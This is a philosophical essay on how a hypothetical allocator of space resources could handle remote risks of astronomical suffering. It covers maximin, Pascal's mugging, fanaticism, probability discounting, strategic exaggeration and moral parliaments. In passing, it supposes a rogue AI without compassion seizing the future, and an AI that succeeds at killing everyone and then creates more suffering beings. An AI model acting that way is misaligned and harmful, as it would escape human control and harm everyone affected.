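Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, make two objections to hastening extinction. First, people could work directly on whatever might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. For any given reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to make a happy or middling future more likely than to make extinction more likely, however averse to risk someone is. Second, voluntary extinction would need everyone to take part, and realistic methods would involve means such as war and dangerous weapons, which would also increase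 the chance of a miserable future.

Both objections apply to an allocator that wants to keep space empty. It could put the same effort into preventing tyranny or banning cruel simulations, and it might have to use force to stop people from leaving Earth.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that aversion to risk and concern about suffering can favour different choices. Suppose there are two inhabited planets, ours and another. There is a 30% chance that both become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance that both become utopias, worth +100 each. Humanity can die out now, or wait for a 50% chance of being able to reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there too. Someone who squares probabilities thinks the gamble is not worth taking on either planet. Yet they would rather humanity died out now (a score of −2) than waited for a chance to stop the other planet's gamble (a score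 of −15.5).

### Exclusion has a worst case too

The argument so far covers only what could go wrong if the allocator includes a value system. Excluding one can also lead to vast suffering.

Keeping groups out of space permanently requires the power to stop every launch, and a tyrant might seize that power. The excluded groups might also fight back. If the allocator gives everything to people who want to minimise suffering, those people might later change their aims, because nobody knows how to preserve goals through centuries of self-modification.

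They could also be wrong about which things suffer. Tomasik thinks there is perhaps a 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would conclude that ordinary physical processes across much of the universe contain suffering. Even leaving space empty carries a remote risk, because aliens might settle it.

Suppose, then, that each option has one possible outcome worth −1,000,000,000:

| Option | A remote route to vast suffering | Worst outcome |
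|---|---|---|
| Include V | V's projects go slightly wrong | −1,000,000,000 |
| Exclude V | V's followers start a war over space | −1,000,000,000 |
| Include only suffering-minimisers | Their successors abandon their aims | −1,000,000,000 |
| Leave space empty | Cruel aliens settle it | −1,000,000,000 |

All four options now tie under maximin, so it can't guide the choice. The one-third share for V used to guarantee at least −20 but no longer guarantees anything useful. Lowering one option's worst outcome to −1,000,000,001 would rule that option out under maximin, although nobody could measure such a small difference. The allocator could break the tie between including and excluding V by comparing the next-worst outcomes, −100 and −70, but then astronomical suffering would not affect the choice.

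Minimax regret does choose between including and excluding V, but for a poor reason. Suppose either option might lead to the disaster while the other turns out as in the original table. The largest regret from including V is 1,000,000,020, because excluding it could have been worth +20. The largest regret from excluding V is 1,000,000,080, because including it could have been worth +80. The rule therefore includes V, based on a difference of 60 points in about a billion.

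### Many gods and mere possibilities

Manson found the same weakness in the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies a precaution. The argument about astronomical suffering has the same form, and the precaution is excluding a value system.

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) reports that Manson compares the principle to Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because unbelievers might suffer forever. The standard reply is that there are many possible gods. For all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe only to avoid harm, so belief might also lead to eternal suffering. Similarly, any precaution against a catastrophe might cause another catastrophe.

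Some appeals to a remote possibility are reasonable despite this objection. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should still listen, because he has nothing important to gain by pulling the trigger.

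The difficulty is that people can invent such arguments without limit. Almost any action could start a conflict that ends in war. Hansson, who was writing about nanotechnology, therefore proposes two tests:

- **Alternative effects:** Could the same action just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much? Brain implants might let someone control people's behaviour, but they might also help disabled people to move.
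- **Alternative causes:** Could the feared effect happen just as plausibly without the action? Nanotechnology might widen the gap between people who have it and people who don't, but so might any other useful technology that received the money instead.

If the possibilities on each side are equally plausible and important, the argument against the action fails, but this doesn't show that the action is right.

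Suppose V's opponents warn that V's followers might start a war that ends in astronomical suffering. V's rivals might start one too, and so might V's followers if they got nothing, so the warning fails the test of alternative causes. V's followers might also use their resources to stop a cruel rival, which is an alternative effect. A warning that they plan to cover thousands of planets with wild animals is more convincing, because most other groups have no such plan. The tests therefore support excluding or restricting some value systems, but they don't support excluding almost all of them.

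### Do the remote dangers balance?

If inventing a danger on the other side were enough to dismiss a warning, we could dismiss every warning. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, contrasts philosophers, who enjoy imagining gods with strange motives, with the safety engineers of nuclear power plants, who can't safely do the same. An engineer who suspects a valve is faulty doesn't ignore the suspicion just because a new valve might conceivably be worse.

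If suffering is all that matters, some evidence favours leaving space empty, since a species confined to one planet has far less energy with which to create suffering minds. A possible danger of leaving it empty is that aliens settle it instead, and Tomasik uses a simple model to consider how much this matters.

Tomasik supposes that aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering if they settled our part of the universe and that compassionate humans would cause half a unit. But humans might lose control to something without compassion, such as a rogue AI, which would also cause 1 unit. If the chance of this is 50%, human settlement causes an average of 0.75 units. Settling first therefore reduces suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 75%. Tomasik thinks a figure that high is hard to justify, though he says his calculations involve many assumptions and remains unsure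 whether colonisation is good or bad.

The model doesn't include the dangers of forcing everyone to stay on Earth. These could be large if Tomasik is right that someone will probably try to settle space and that only extreme measures could prevent it.

When the choice is between value systems, it is much less clear which is more dangerous. Compassionate groups are less likely to tolerate suffering, but they may also create more minds that can suffer. A group that wants its enemies to suffer forever is clearly more dangerous than one that doesn't. For most other pairs of groups, there is little evidence either way.

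The allocator could require some evidence before it counts a danger, but Turner and Hartzell point out that it is hard to say how much. Weighing the evidence also means giving up maximin. Once probabilities matter, the allocator has to consider the chance that keeping space empty would lose something good.

### The benevolent world-exploder

Giving everything to suffering-minimisers has another apparent problem. The strongest form of negative utilitarianism holds that the only moral aim is to minimise suffering. Critics object that a negative utilitarian who could painlessly kill everyone, whom they call a "benevolent world-exploder", would have a duty to do it, because the dead don't suffer. If they are right, following the argument from caution could put the whole future in the hands of people who would kill everyone.

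Knutsson (2019) reports in *The world destruction argument* that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made this objection to his own moral view in 1955, and that R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, has similar implications. Suppose that everyone lives in a paradise without suffering, and someone could kill them all and replace them with beings who would be slightly happier in total. This would be right under traditional utilitarianism, but wrong under negative utilitarianism if the killing or the new beings would add any suffering.

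Knutsson finds the traditional utilitarian's killing harder to accept, because killing to prevent harm generally seems less objectionable than killing to create more happiness. For example, police officers may shoot someone to stop them from murdering bystanders, but not to make room for happier people.

He also doubts that killing everyone would minimise suffering in practice. If only humans died, wild animals would have more room and nobody would be left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, it might evolve again. Most methods of killing everyone would probably fail, and an AI that succeeded might then create far more sentient beings in space. But he also lists opposing considerations, for example that extinction would prevent humans from spreading suffering to other planets, and he doesn't claim to settle the matter.

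In the discussion thread *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, a critic says that even fully convinced consequentialists would have wanted to commit in advance to not replacing everyone. Knutsson responds by imagining a totalitarian leader who already dominates everyone on Earth and has the technology to kill and replace them. Such a leader would need other people's trust less, and so would have less reason to make that commitment.

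Knutsson's reply is a good answer to traditional utilitarians who use the objection against negative utilitarians. It doesn't help an allocator who rejects both views, perhaps because they believe people have a right not to be killed. That allocator has a reason to forbid every group that receives a share from killing, and to avoid trusting any one group with everything. Some philosophers have revised negative utilitarianism instead. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) bases a version on needs rather than pleasure and pain, partly to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

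### Why suffering reducers recommend compromise

Several writers who prioritize preventing suffering don't want to exclude everyone else. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines two equally powerful groups competing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each group values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so a fight is worth 50 to each on average.

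They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. If the ecologists also get lifelike robot animals and simulations without suffering, each group might value the deal at 60.

Not everyone would accept such a deal. Someone who thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size would get only a quarter of the possible value from half of all matter, so they would prefer a 50% chance of getting everything. Tomasik thinks people like this are rare.

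In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he adds that people who want to reduce suffering have almost no chance of stopping space colonisation, but a much better chance of influencing how it happens. They could accept colonisation in return for limits on spreading wildlife and running painful simulations. He also worries that if they tried to obstruct everyone else, others might despise them and take suffering less seriously. Knutsson likewise mentions strong tactical reasons to accommodate other people's wishes.

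Most of these reasons apply only to a group that is weak. An allocator that controlled access to space wouldn't need to bargain for influence, and it wouldn't have the same worries about its reputation if it excluded the other groups. But the proposed bargains are useful to it because they show that the danger from a value system depends partly on the rules attached to its share. For example, Tomasik describes a robotics company that uses a painful training algorithm and agrees to use it only when an ethics committee accepts that it is necessary. The company keeps the most important uses, and the robots suffer much less.

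The Sentience Institute recommends "cautious longtermism", which means making sure that the future people would build is worth living in before they colonise the universe. An allocator could do this by making each group's share conditional on safeguards against suffering and delaying settlement until someone can enforce those safeguards.

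## How much should a tiny probability of enormous harm count?

Maximin gives an unlikely disaster the same weight as a likely one. Expected value multiplies each harm by its probability, but a large enough harm can still outweigh everything else. Suppose that, whichever theory is true, including V has a one-in-a-million chance of causing astronomical suffering worth −1,000,000,000. This lowers the expected value of inclusion by 1,000 points. In the original example, inclusion's largest possible lead over exclusion was 150 points, when the allocator was certain of theory B, so the allocator now excludes V whatever its credence in theory A.

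A much smaller chance can also be decisive. At a credence of 0.5, inclusion led by 15 points, and a chance of about one in 67 million is enough to cancel that lead.

Exclusion has remote dangers too, such as a war over space. If it also has a one-in-a-million chance of the same disaster, the two dangers cancel out and the allocator can go back to comparing its credence with 5/9. But if the chance under exclusion is 1.1 in a million, exclusion loses 1,100 points and inclusion only 1,000. An allocator that is 90% sure of theory A would then include V because of a difference of one in ten million, which nobody could measure.

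*Pascalian fanaticism* means letting a tiny probability of an enormous value or disvalue decide a choice. It is unrelated to ideological fanaticism, and a calm, open-minded person can arrive at it by calculating correctly.

### Pascal's mugging

The best-known illustration is a dialogue by Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him many times the money the next day. Pascal refuses. He gives the mugger perhaps a one-in-1,000 chance of keeping a modest promise, but a much lower chance of keeping a promise to repay 2,000 times the money, since he doubts the mugger has that much.

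The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can produce any finite number of happy days. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep any promise, however extravagant. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal expects to gain 100 happy days by giving up one, and he hands over the wallet.

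Pascal was safe as long as he gave larger promises lower probabilities. He lost his wallet because he gave every promise the same probability, so the mugger only had to name a large enough number. The allocator is in the same position if it gives V a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster and then lets someone else say how bad the disaster would be.

Pascal's mugging can work even on someone who refuses to believe in magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint in a present-day pub. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on tiny but realistic chances that everyday actions will affect it. Warnings about V can rely on the same kind of reasoning.

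### Fifty thousand good trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that avoiding Pascalian fanaticism also has unwelcome consequences. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. This seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², or about 99.8%. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

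Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have one of three unattractive features. The first is *recklessness*, which means that however good a certain outcome is, you should give it up for even a tiny chance of a prize, no matter how tiny the chance, if the prize is large enough. Maximising expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

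The second is *timidity*, which means refusing one of the trades, however large the new prize, to avoid a tiny drop in probability. Suppose a timid person prefers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Changing the first option to a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999 seems to make it much better. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one life from the smaller, the option is a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and nothing otherwise, which the timid person has already rejected. At some step, they must have valued a 0.1% chance of saving one more person above a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many.

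The remaining way out is to deny transitivity, the rule that if one ticket beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. You could then approve of every trade and still not prefer the last ticket to the first. But if you prefer the first to the last, you should be willing to pay something to get it back, and the devil can take your payment and offer the same trades again.

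The same argument works for suffering, with the trades in reverse. You start with less than one chance in 10²¹ of suffering for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. Each trade cuts the duration to a tenth and makes the suffering very slightly more likely. Every trade seems prudent, but the last one leaves you certain to suffer for a year. An allocator that excludes V because of a remote risk of disaster may be reasoning this way, accepting a probable loss of the great good to avoid a minute chance of something worse.

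To stop the series, the allocator would have to refuse a trade that greatly reduced the suffering and barely changed its probability. Beckstead and Thomas find this refusal even harder to defend than refusing a trade for more happy years, because it takes extra risks with the worst outcomes.

### Wilkinson's defence

Some philosophers think we should accept Pascalian fanaticism. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice, however small that chance is.

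He expects most people to disagree, but he doesn't trust their intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance.

His main argument relies only on *stochastic dominance*, a weaker principle than maximising expected value. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one.

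Suppose you reject a one-in-a-million gamble in favour of a modest certain good. If what matters is the total value of the world, your uncertainty about how well life went in the Indus Valley civilisation 4,000 years ago affects the total under both options, even though your choice can't change the past. Wilkinson shows that if you are uncertain enough about the past, and extreme possibilities are likely enough, the gamble can stochastically dominate the certain good, and you would then have to take it. Yet you also know that if you studied the Indus Valley for years and learned exactly what happened, you would reject the gamble again, whatever you had discovered. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than accepting the gamble from the start.

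The argument requires enormous uncertainty about the value of the past. If the choice is between a certain good worth 1 and a one-in-a-million gamble, the spread of possible values has to be around a million. Wilkinson admits that we may know enough about an ancient civilisation to rule out a spread that wide. He also cites Tarsney's argument that uncertainty about life on distant planets is large enough for gambles with chances of about one in a billion. You could instead evaluate only the difference your choice makes, which would leave the Indus Valley out of the calculation, but this approach has critics too.

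Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness leads to strange results too. The St Petersburg gamble has a 1/2 chance of paying 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, a 1/8 chance of paying 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Anyone who maximises expected value therefore prefers the gamble to every prize it could pay, and would trade whatever they won for another go at the same gamble. Beckstead and Thomas construct similar gambles for reckless theories that don't use expected value.

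Reckless people also tend to become obsessed with infinite rewards. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could build an extremely good utopia, but if they were reckless, they would probably devote nearly everything to searching for infinite value, and keep searching as their hopes faded.

The philosopher Bradley Monton raises the more practical objection that we live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in morality, because countless people make moral choices and some of their unlikely gambles will succeed. That reply is much weaker for the allocator, because it divides up the universe only once.

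Tarsney prefers a middle position called permissivism, on which reason neither requires nor forbids such gambles. According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, a forum post about his paper, he argues that people who dislike fanaticism should adopt this view. It would let the allocator either exclude V because of a remote chance of disaster or include V despite it. Permissivism avoids the paradoxes because it doesn't recommend either choice.

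### Ignoring very small probabilities

In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, Pascal could keep his wallet by ignoring any sufficiently improbable outcome. Monton defends this policy in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposing that we treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the idea in a letter of 1714.

If the allocator ignores anything less likely than one in 100,000, the one-in-a-million disaster no longer counts, and V is included whenever the credence in theory A is below 5/9. But the allocator must then also ignore equally remote reasons for including V. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that V's followers would prevent another group from causing a disaster of the same size, that chance would otherwise count for 1,000 points in V's favour, but the allocator would ignore it. If the credence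 in theory B falls below one in 100,000, the great good also stops counting, whatever its size.

The policy's advice also depends on how people describe the possibilities. Suppose V's projects could go disastrously wrong in a thousand separate ways, each with a chance of one in a million. If the allocator considers them one at a time, it ignores them all. Together they have a chance of about one in a thousand, which is a hundred times the threshold, and an expected harm of about 1,000,000 points. V's opponents will therefore want to add the dangers up, while its followers will prefer to list them separately.

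Beckstead and Thomas describe a version called *tail discounting* that avoids this difficulty. The allocator ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, then ignores the worst and best one-in-100,000 portions of the probability except to break ties. Whether the disaster counts depends on the total chance of an outcome at least that bad, which is the same however anyone divides it up. The thousand dangers now count together, and the allocator excludes V.

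This version still gives odd advice near the threshold. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below the threshold can be no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above it, of creating one life. A very unlikely disaster can also still determine what the allocator does. If the disaster has a chance of 1.1 in 100,000, only the part above the threshold counts, but that part still subtracts 1,000 points, which is enough to decide the choice. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either to fanatical choices or to circular preferences. He thinks letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

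Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who simply ignores a danger will also be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, or between a bad outcome and a far worse one. For example, an allocator might see no reason to prefer a version of V's plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster to one with a one-in-a-million chance, even if the safer version cost almost nothing extra.

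It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to an outcome's total probability or to the amount a choice adds to it. According to the summary of Tarsney's paper, realistic choices about existential risk usually involve small changes in middling probabilities. If astronomical suffering already has a 5% chance of happening, including V might raise it to 5.0001%. The outcome is far too likely to ignore, but V adds only a one-in-a-million chance. An allocator that applies the threshold to the total still excludes V, while one that applies it to the increase ignores the risk V adds. The second approach would admit a million such groups one at a time, because each adds too little risk to count.

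Petra Kosonen's guest essay *Expected Value Fanaticism* also covers discounting based on knowledge, which ignores possibilities that we know won't happen instead of everything below a certain probability. That suits the mugging, because Pascal can reasonably claim to know that the mugger has no magical powers. But an allocator could hardly claim to know that nothing will go wrong in a project the size of a galaxy.

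### Limiting how much an outcome can count

Another remedy is to put a limit on value itself. If no outcome can count as worse than −1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of disaster lowers an option's expected value by at most a thousandth of a point. A one-in-a-thousand chance lowers it by at most 1 point, whether the danger is counted whole or as a thousand one-in-a-million parts.

A limit on how badly an outcome can score makes very different disasters count almost equally. Suffering that would have scored −1,000,000,000 and suffering a thousand times worse both come out close to −1,000. An allocator facing the smaller disaster for certain would therefore accept a 99% chance of the larger one in exchange for a 1% chance of scoring 0, since that gamble scores about −990. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that such a limit makes sense for suffering, because an extra year of misery doesn't seem to matter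 less when there has already been a lot of it.

A limit on the total value of the world also makes choices depend on events far away. If another galaxy is already full of misery, the total may be close to the limit of −1,000 whatever the allocator does, so V's atrocities would barely change it, even though they would be just as bad for their victims. Wilkinson adds that diminishing returns make sense for apples or money, which are useful for other things, but not for moral value, since one more unit of value is by definition one unit better.

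A lower limit on value weakens the allocator's case for excluding V because of a tiny chance of enormous harm, and an upper limit weakens the case for including V because of a tiny chance of enormous benefit. Limits of -1,000 and +1,000 barely affect the original table. But suppose theory B values V's projects at +1,000,000,000 because they would fill billions of galaxies with happy lives. The upper limit would remove nearly all of that value. Total utilitarians would reject the limit, because on their view a happy life adds the same value however many others exist. By imposing it, the allocator would settle part of the dispute about V before weighing the two theories.

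### Limiting the influence of a moral theory

The remote possibility might be a moral theory instead of an event. Suppose the allocator has a credence of one in a million in theory C, on which including V is worth −1,000,000,000 and excluding it is worth 0. C again lowers the expected value of inclusion by 1,000 points, so it determines the choice even though the allocator is almost certain that it is false. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, observes that treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts leads to this problem.

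Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version, using the theorem of Harsanyi's that Hänni and Popper also rely on. Suppose that each theory ranks gambles by expected utility, a numerical score for outcomes, and that you do the same. Suppose also that you never go against a preference on which all your theories agree. Then your own scores must be a weighted sum of the theories' scores:

*u* = α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + … + αₙ*u*ₙ

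Every weight α is positive, so if one theory has no upper limit on its scores, the sum normally has none either, however small that theory's weight. Any credence in a reckless theory therefore makes you reckless, except in unusual cases where other theories cancel it out.

MacAskill and colleagues defend maximising expected value as the default approach to moral uncertainty, so they have to deal with this problem. When theories have no common unit, they equalise the theories' variances, which limits each theory's influence. If there are only two options, this puts the options 2 points apart on every theory. Theory C then affects the result by only two millionths of a point, as does an equally improbable theory on which V's projects are worth 1,000,000,000. Beckstead and Thomas's proof doesn't apply here because the weights now depend on the available options.

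This protects the allocator from improbable moral theories but not from improbable events. Suppose the disaster could happen whether A or B is true, and both theories value it at −1,000,000,000. Inclusion is then worth −1,100 on theory A and −920 on theory B, while exclusion is still worth +20 and −70. Both theories now favour exclusion, so changing how much influence each one has can't change the result. My Favourite Theory would also exclude V.

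### When the estimate may be wrong

These remedies take the probability of disaster as given. Nobody has records of how often galaxy-scale projects lead to astronomical suffering, so any figure has to come from an argument, which may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that when an estimated probability is very small, the chance that the estimate is wrong can matter more than the estimate itself.

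Suppose analysts put the chance that V will cause the disaster at one in a billion, for an expected cost of 1 point. There is also a one-in-1,000 chance that their reasoning is badly flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The overall probability is

0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.001 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/10,000,000

This is about a hundred times the analysts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake. It raises the expected loss to about 101 points, which is enough to exclude V at a credence of 0.5.

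A probability threshold doesn't avoid the problem, because the allocator can safely ignore a danger as too unlikely only if it trusts the estimate of that danger's probability. Very few arguments about the distant future are reliable to one part in 100,000, and the same is true of arguments that excluding V is safe.

Mistakes can also make a danger look larger than it is. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected utility calculations. Suppose assessors examine 10,000 plans for the allocator, and only one has an expected loss of 1,000 points. If they always detect that plan but wrongly give the same figure to 1% of the others, they will raise about 100 false alarms and one true one. A plan with a reported loss of 1,000 then has a true expected loss of only about 10, and an allocator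 with a credence of 0.5 would still include V.

Whether to adjust an estimate up or down depends on where it came from. If analysts examined V's plan and found almost no danger, the main worry is that they missed something. If someone went looking for a danger large enough to win the argument, a false alarm is more likely.

Allowing for false alarms has a limit, though. If the next warning is of a disaster a thousand times worse, the expected harm rises too, unless the allocator finds it at least a thousand times less credible. Pascal had good reason to doubt larger promises of money, because few muggers could pay them. The allocator has less reason to doubt a larger disaster, because a civilisation that could fill one galaxy with suffering minds might be able to fill a thousand.

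## What happens when rivals gain by exaggerating the danger?

Much of what the allocator hears about V's dangers will come from groups that want V's share of the resources. So far the example has taken the values in the table as given. In practice, supporters of theory A would have to tell the allocator how bad including V would be, and V's followers would have to tell it how bad exclusion would be. If a frightening enough report gets a rival excluded, every group gains by describing its rivals as catastrophic. (Groups can also make things worse by carrying out threats, but here they only have to talk.)

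A group can gain by exaggerating the danger without lying. If each group sincerely imagines the worst its rivals might do, the groups that imagine the most harm will gain the most.

Maximin is the easiest rule to exploit, because one terrible possibility is enough and nobody has to show that it is likely. In the original table, maximin excludes V. V's followers can reverse this by reporting −101 for exclusion instead of −70, and A's supporters can then reverse it again by reporting −102 for inclusion. V's followers don't need to claim that exclusion makes much difference, because claiming that life on theory B is worse whatever happens to V can also change maximin's choice.

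Expected value is harder to exploit because an invented disaster counts only in proportion to its probability, but exaggeration can still change the result. If A's supporters report −400 for inclusion, expected value favours excluding V whenever the credence in theory A is above 26%, instead of 56%.

### An arms race over V's share

Minimax regret depends only on the gaps between the options, so each side gains by claiming a wider gap. When the allocator can divide the resources, V's share under this rule is the gap on theory B divided by the sum of the two gaps. With honest reports, the gaps are 120 on theory A and 150 on theory B, so V gets 150/270, or 5/9.

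Suppose A's advocates claim that inclusion is worth −400 instead of −100. A's gap grows to 420, and V's share falls to 150/570, or 26%. If B's advocates respond by claiming that exclusion is worth −370 instead of −70, B's gap grows to 450, and V's share rises to 450/870, or 52%.

| V's share | B's advocates are honest | B's advocates exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| A's advocates are honest | 56% | 79% |
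| A's advocates exaggerate | 26% | 52% |

Each side does better by exaggerating, whatever the other side does. Neither has a reason to stop at 300 points, because a side that makes a larger claim always moves V's share further in the direction it wants.

When both sides exaggerate by the same amount, V's share ends up close to where it started, but the reports no longer carry any information. Suppose inclusion is in fact worth −400 on theory A, and only B's advocates are exaggerating. The allocator receives the same two reports and again gives V 52%. If theory A is true, the regret is then 217, compared with 111 if both sides had reported honestly.

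### Can any rule make honesty pay?

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting systems in which voters rank the options, three or more options can win, and chance plays no part. In any such system, either one voter always decides the outcome, or some voter will sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard also proved a more general version, which covers procedures where people report something other than a ranking, such as scores.

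The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that have to work for any preferences people might have. When preferences are more restricted, some rules give nobody a reason to lie. Choosing the median favourite is one such rule if the options lie along a line and each voter prefers options closer to their favourite. V's possible shares lie along a line, but the median rule wouldn't help here because it uses only each side's favourite share. The allocator already knows that A's supporters want 0 and B's want 1, and needs to find out how much each side has at stake.

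For V, a simpler argument leads to the same conclusion as the theorem. A's supporters always want V's share to be smaller, so they have a reason to make any report that would shrink it, whether or not the report is true. They can't exploit a rule that ignores their reports, but then the allocator learns nothing from them. To learn anything about the stakes, the allocator has to penalize exaggeration or check the claims.

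### Fixed budgets and charges

The allocator could give each side 100 points to spread over several questions, then divide each question between them in proportion to the points each spent on it. Suppose the other question is whether to spread wild animals to barren planets. A's supporters care nine times as much about V as about the animals, so they spend 90 points on V and 10 on the animals. B's supporters spend 30 on V and 70 on the animals. B's supporters spent 30 of the 120 points on V, so V gets a quarter. Neither side can treat every question as a catastrophe, because points spent on one aren't available for the other.

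With these numbers, A's supporters could still gain slightly by strategically spending all 100 points on V. The bigger problem is that a fixed budget limits each side's total influence no matter how much is at stake. If V were the only question, both sides would spend all their points and V would get half, whether inclusion was worth −100 or −400 on theory A.

Someone also has to set the budgets. Kaczmarek and colleagues favour giving each theory a share in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and they report that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. Real groups would then argue with the allocator about how likely their theories are to be right, instead of about how much is at stake.

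Another remedy is to charge for reported stakes. Suppose the allocator must either include V fully or exclude it, and each side owns galaxies elsewhere that it values at one point each. Each side reports its gap. The side with the larger reported gap gets its way and pays one galaxy for each point in the other side's reported gap, as in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid.

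Each side does best by reporting its gap honestly. If both do, B's advocates win with a claim of 150 galaxies and pay 120. A's advocates could win by claiming 420, but they would then pay 150 to avoid a loss of only 120. If their gap really is 420, they win by reporting it and pay 150 to avoid a loss of 420.

However, this remedy works only for groups that can pay. A poor group that reports a real danger would lose to a rich one that invents a danger, and V's possible victims may not exist yet, so they couldn't pay at all. A fanatical group might give up everything it owned to punish its enemies. The payment also has to go to a third party, since the losing side could otherwise profit by overstating its gap. And it has to be made in something both sides value, which could be hard to find if one side wants galaxies and the other wants only to prevent blasphemy.

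### The moral parliament

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea of Bostrom's that gives moral theories influence without measuring how much each has at stake. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates can trade votes and propose compromises before they vote. Newberry and Ord tentatively recommend *proportional chances voting*, under which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority.

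In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pie. The rest is divided between a theory that counts vertebrate welfare (30%), one that counts the welfare of all animals (10%) and one that forbids pork (20%). The curry is better than both other dishes only under the all-animals theory. But most delegates strongly object to the pie and none strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry.

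Suppose the allocator has a credence of 0.6 in theory A, so 60 delegates represent A and 40 represent B. If they vote for what they most want, V has a 40% chance of being included. That lottery is worth −28 on theory A and −10 on theory B. Both groups would prefer the compromise from the bargaining example, which is worth +10 on A and +60 on B, so they would all vote for it.

Without such a compromise, the two sides have no deal to make, even over a partial share. Newberry and Ord don't want an unpopular option to win by luck, so they suggest that the delegates negotiate as if the lottery were real, but that the option with the most votes then wins. The allocator would therefore exclude V by 60 votes to 40.

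Claiming that inclusion is worth −400 wouldn't give A's delegates any more votes. It could even weaken their position, because the lottery would then seem to be worth −148 to them, and B's delegates could hold out for a deal that is much worse for A. The parliament therefore removes the incentive to exaggerate, but A's delegates might do better by understating how much they fear inclusion.

Newberry and Ord note that they could stipulate that the delegates vote honestly. This is legitimate for imaginary delegates but not for representatives of real groups. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that real representatives would also work out that the lottery was fake.

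Another problem with Newberry and Ord's approach is that its choices can go in circles, as they can when minimax regret is used to compare options two at a time. Separate votes on several issues can also produce a combination that every theory ranks below another available one. Putting every issue into a single vote avoids this but makes the decision hopelessly complicated. Newberry and Ord think circular choices are almost unavoidable if high-stakes theories are to be kept from dominating.

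### Equal scrutiny

The allocator could also demand the same quality of evidence from both sides. Investigators might read V's plans, interview former members and study how V's followers have used power before, then do the same for the groups raising the alarm. This would expose many false claims about what V's followers intend. It would do less to correct exaggerated claims about value, since A's advocates could describe V's projects accurately and still overstate how bad they are on theory A. Equal standards may also favour exclusion, since past atrocities leave records but the value lost by excluding a group does not.

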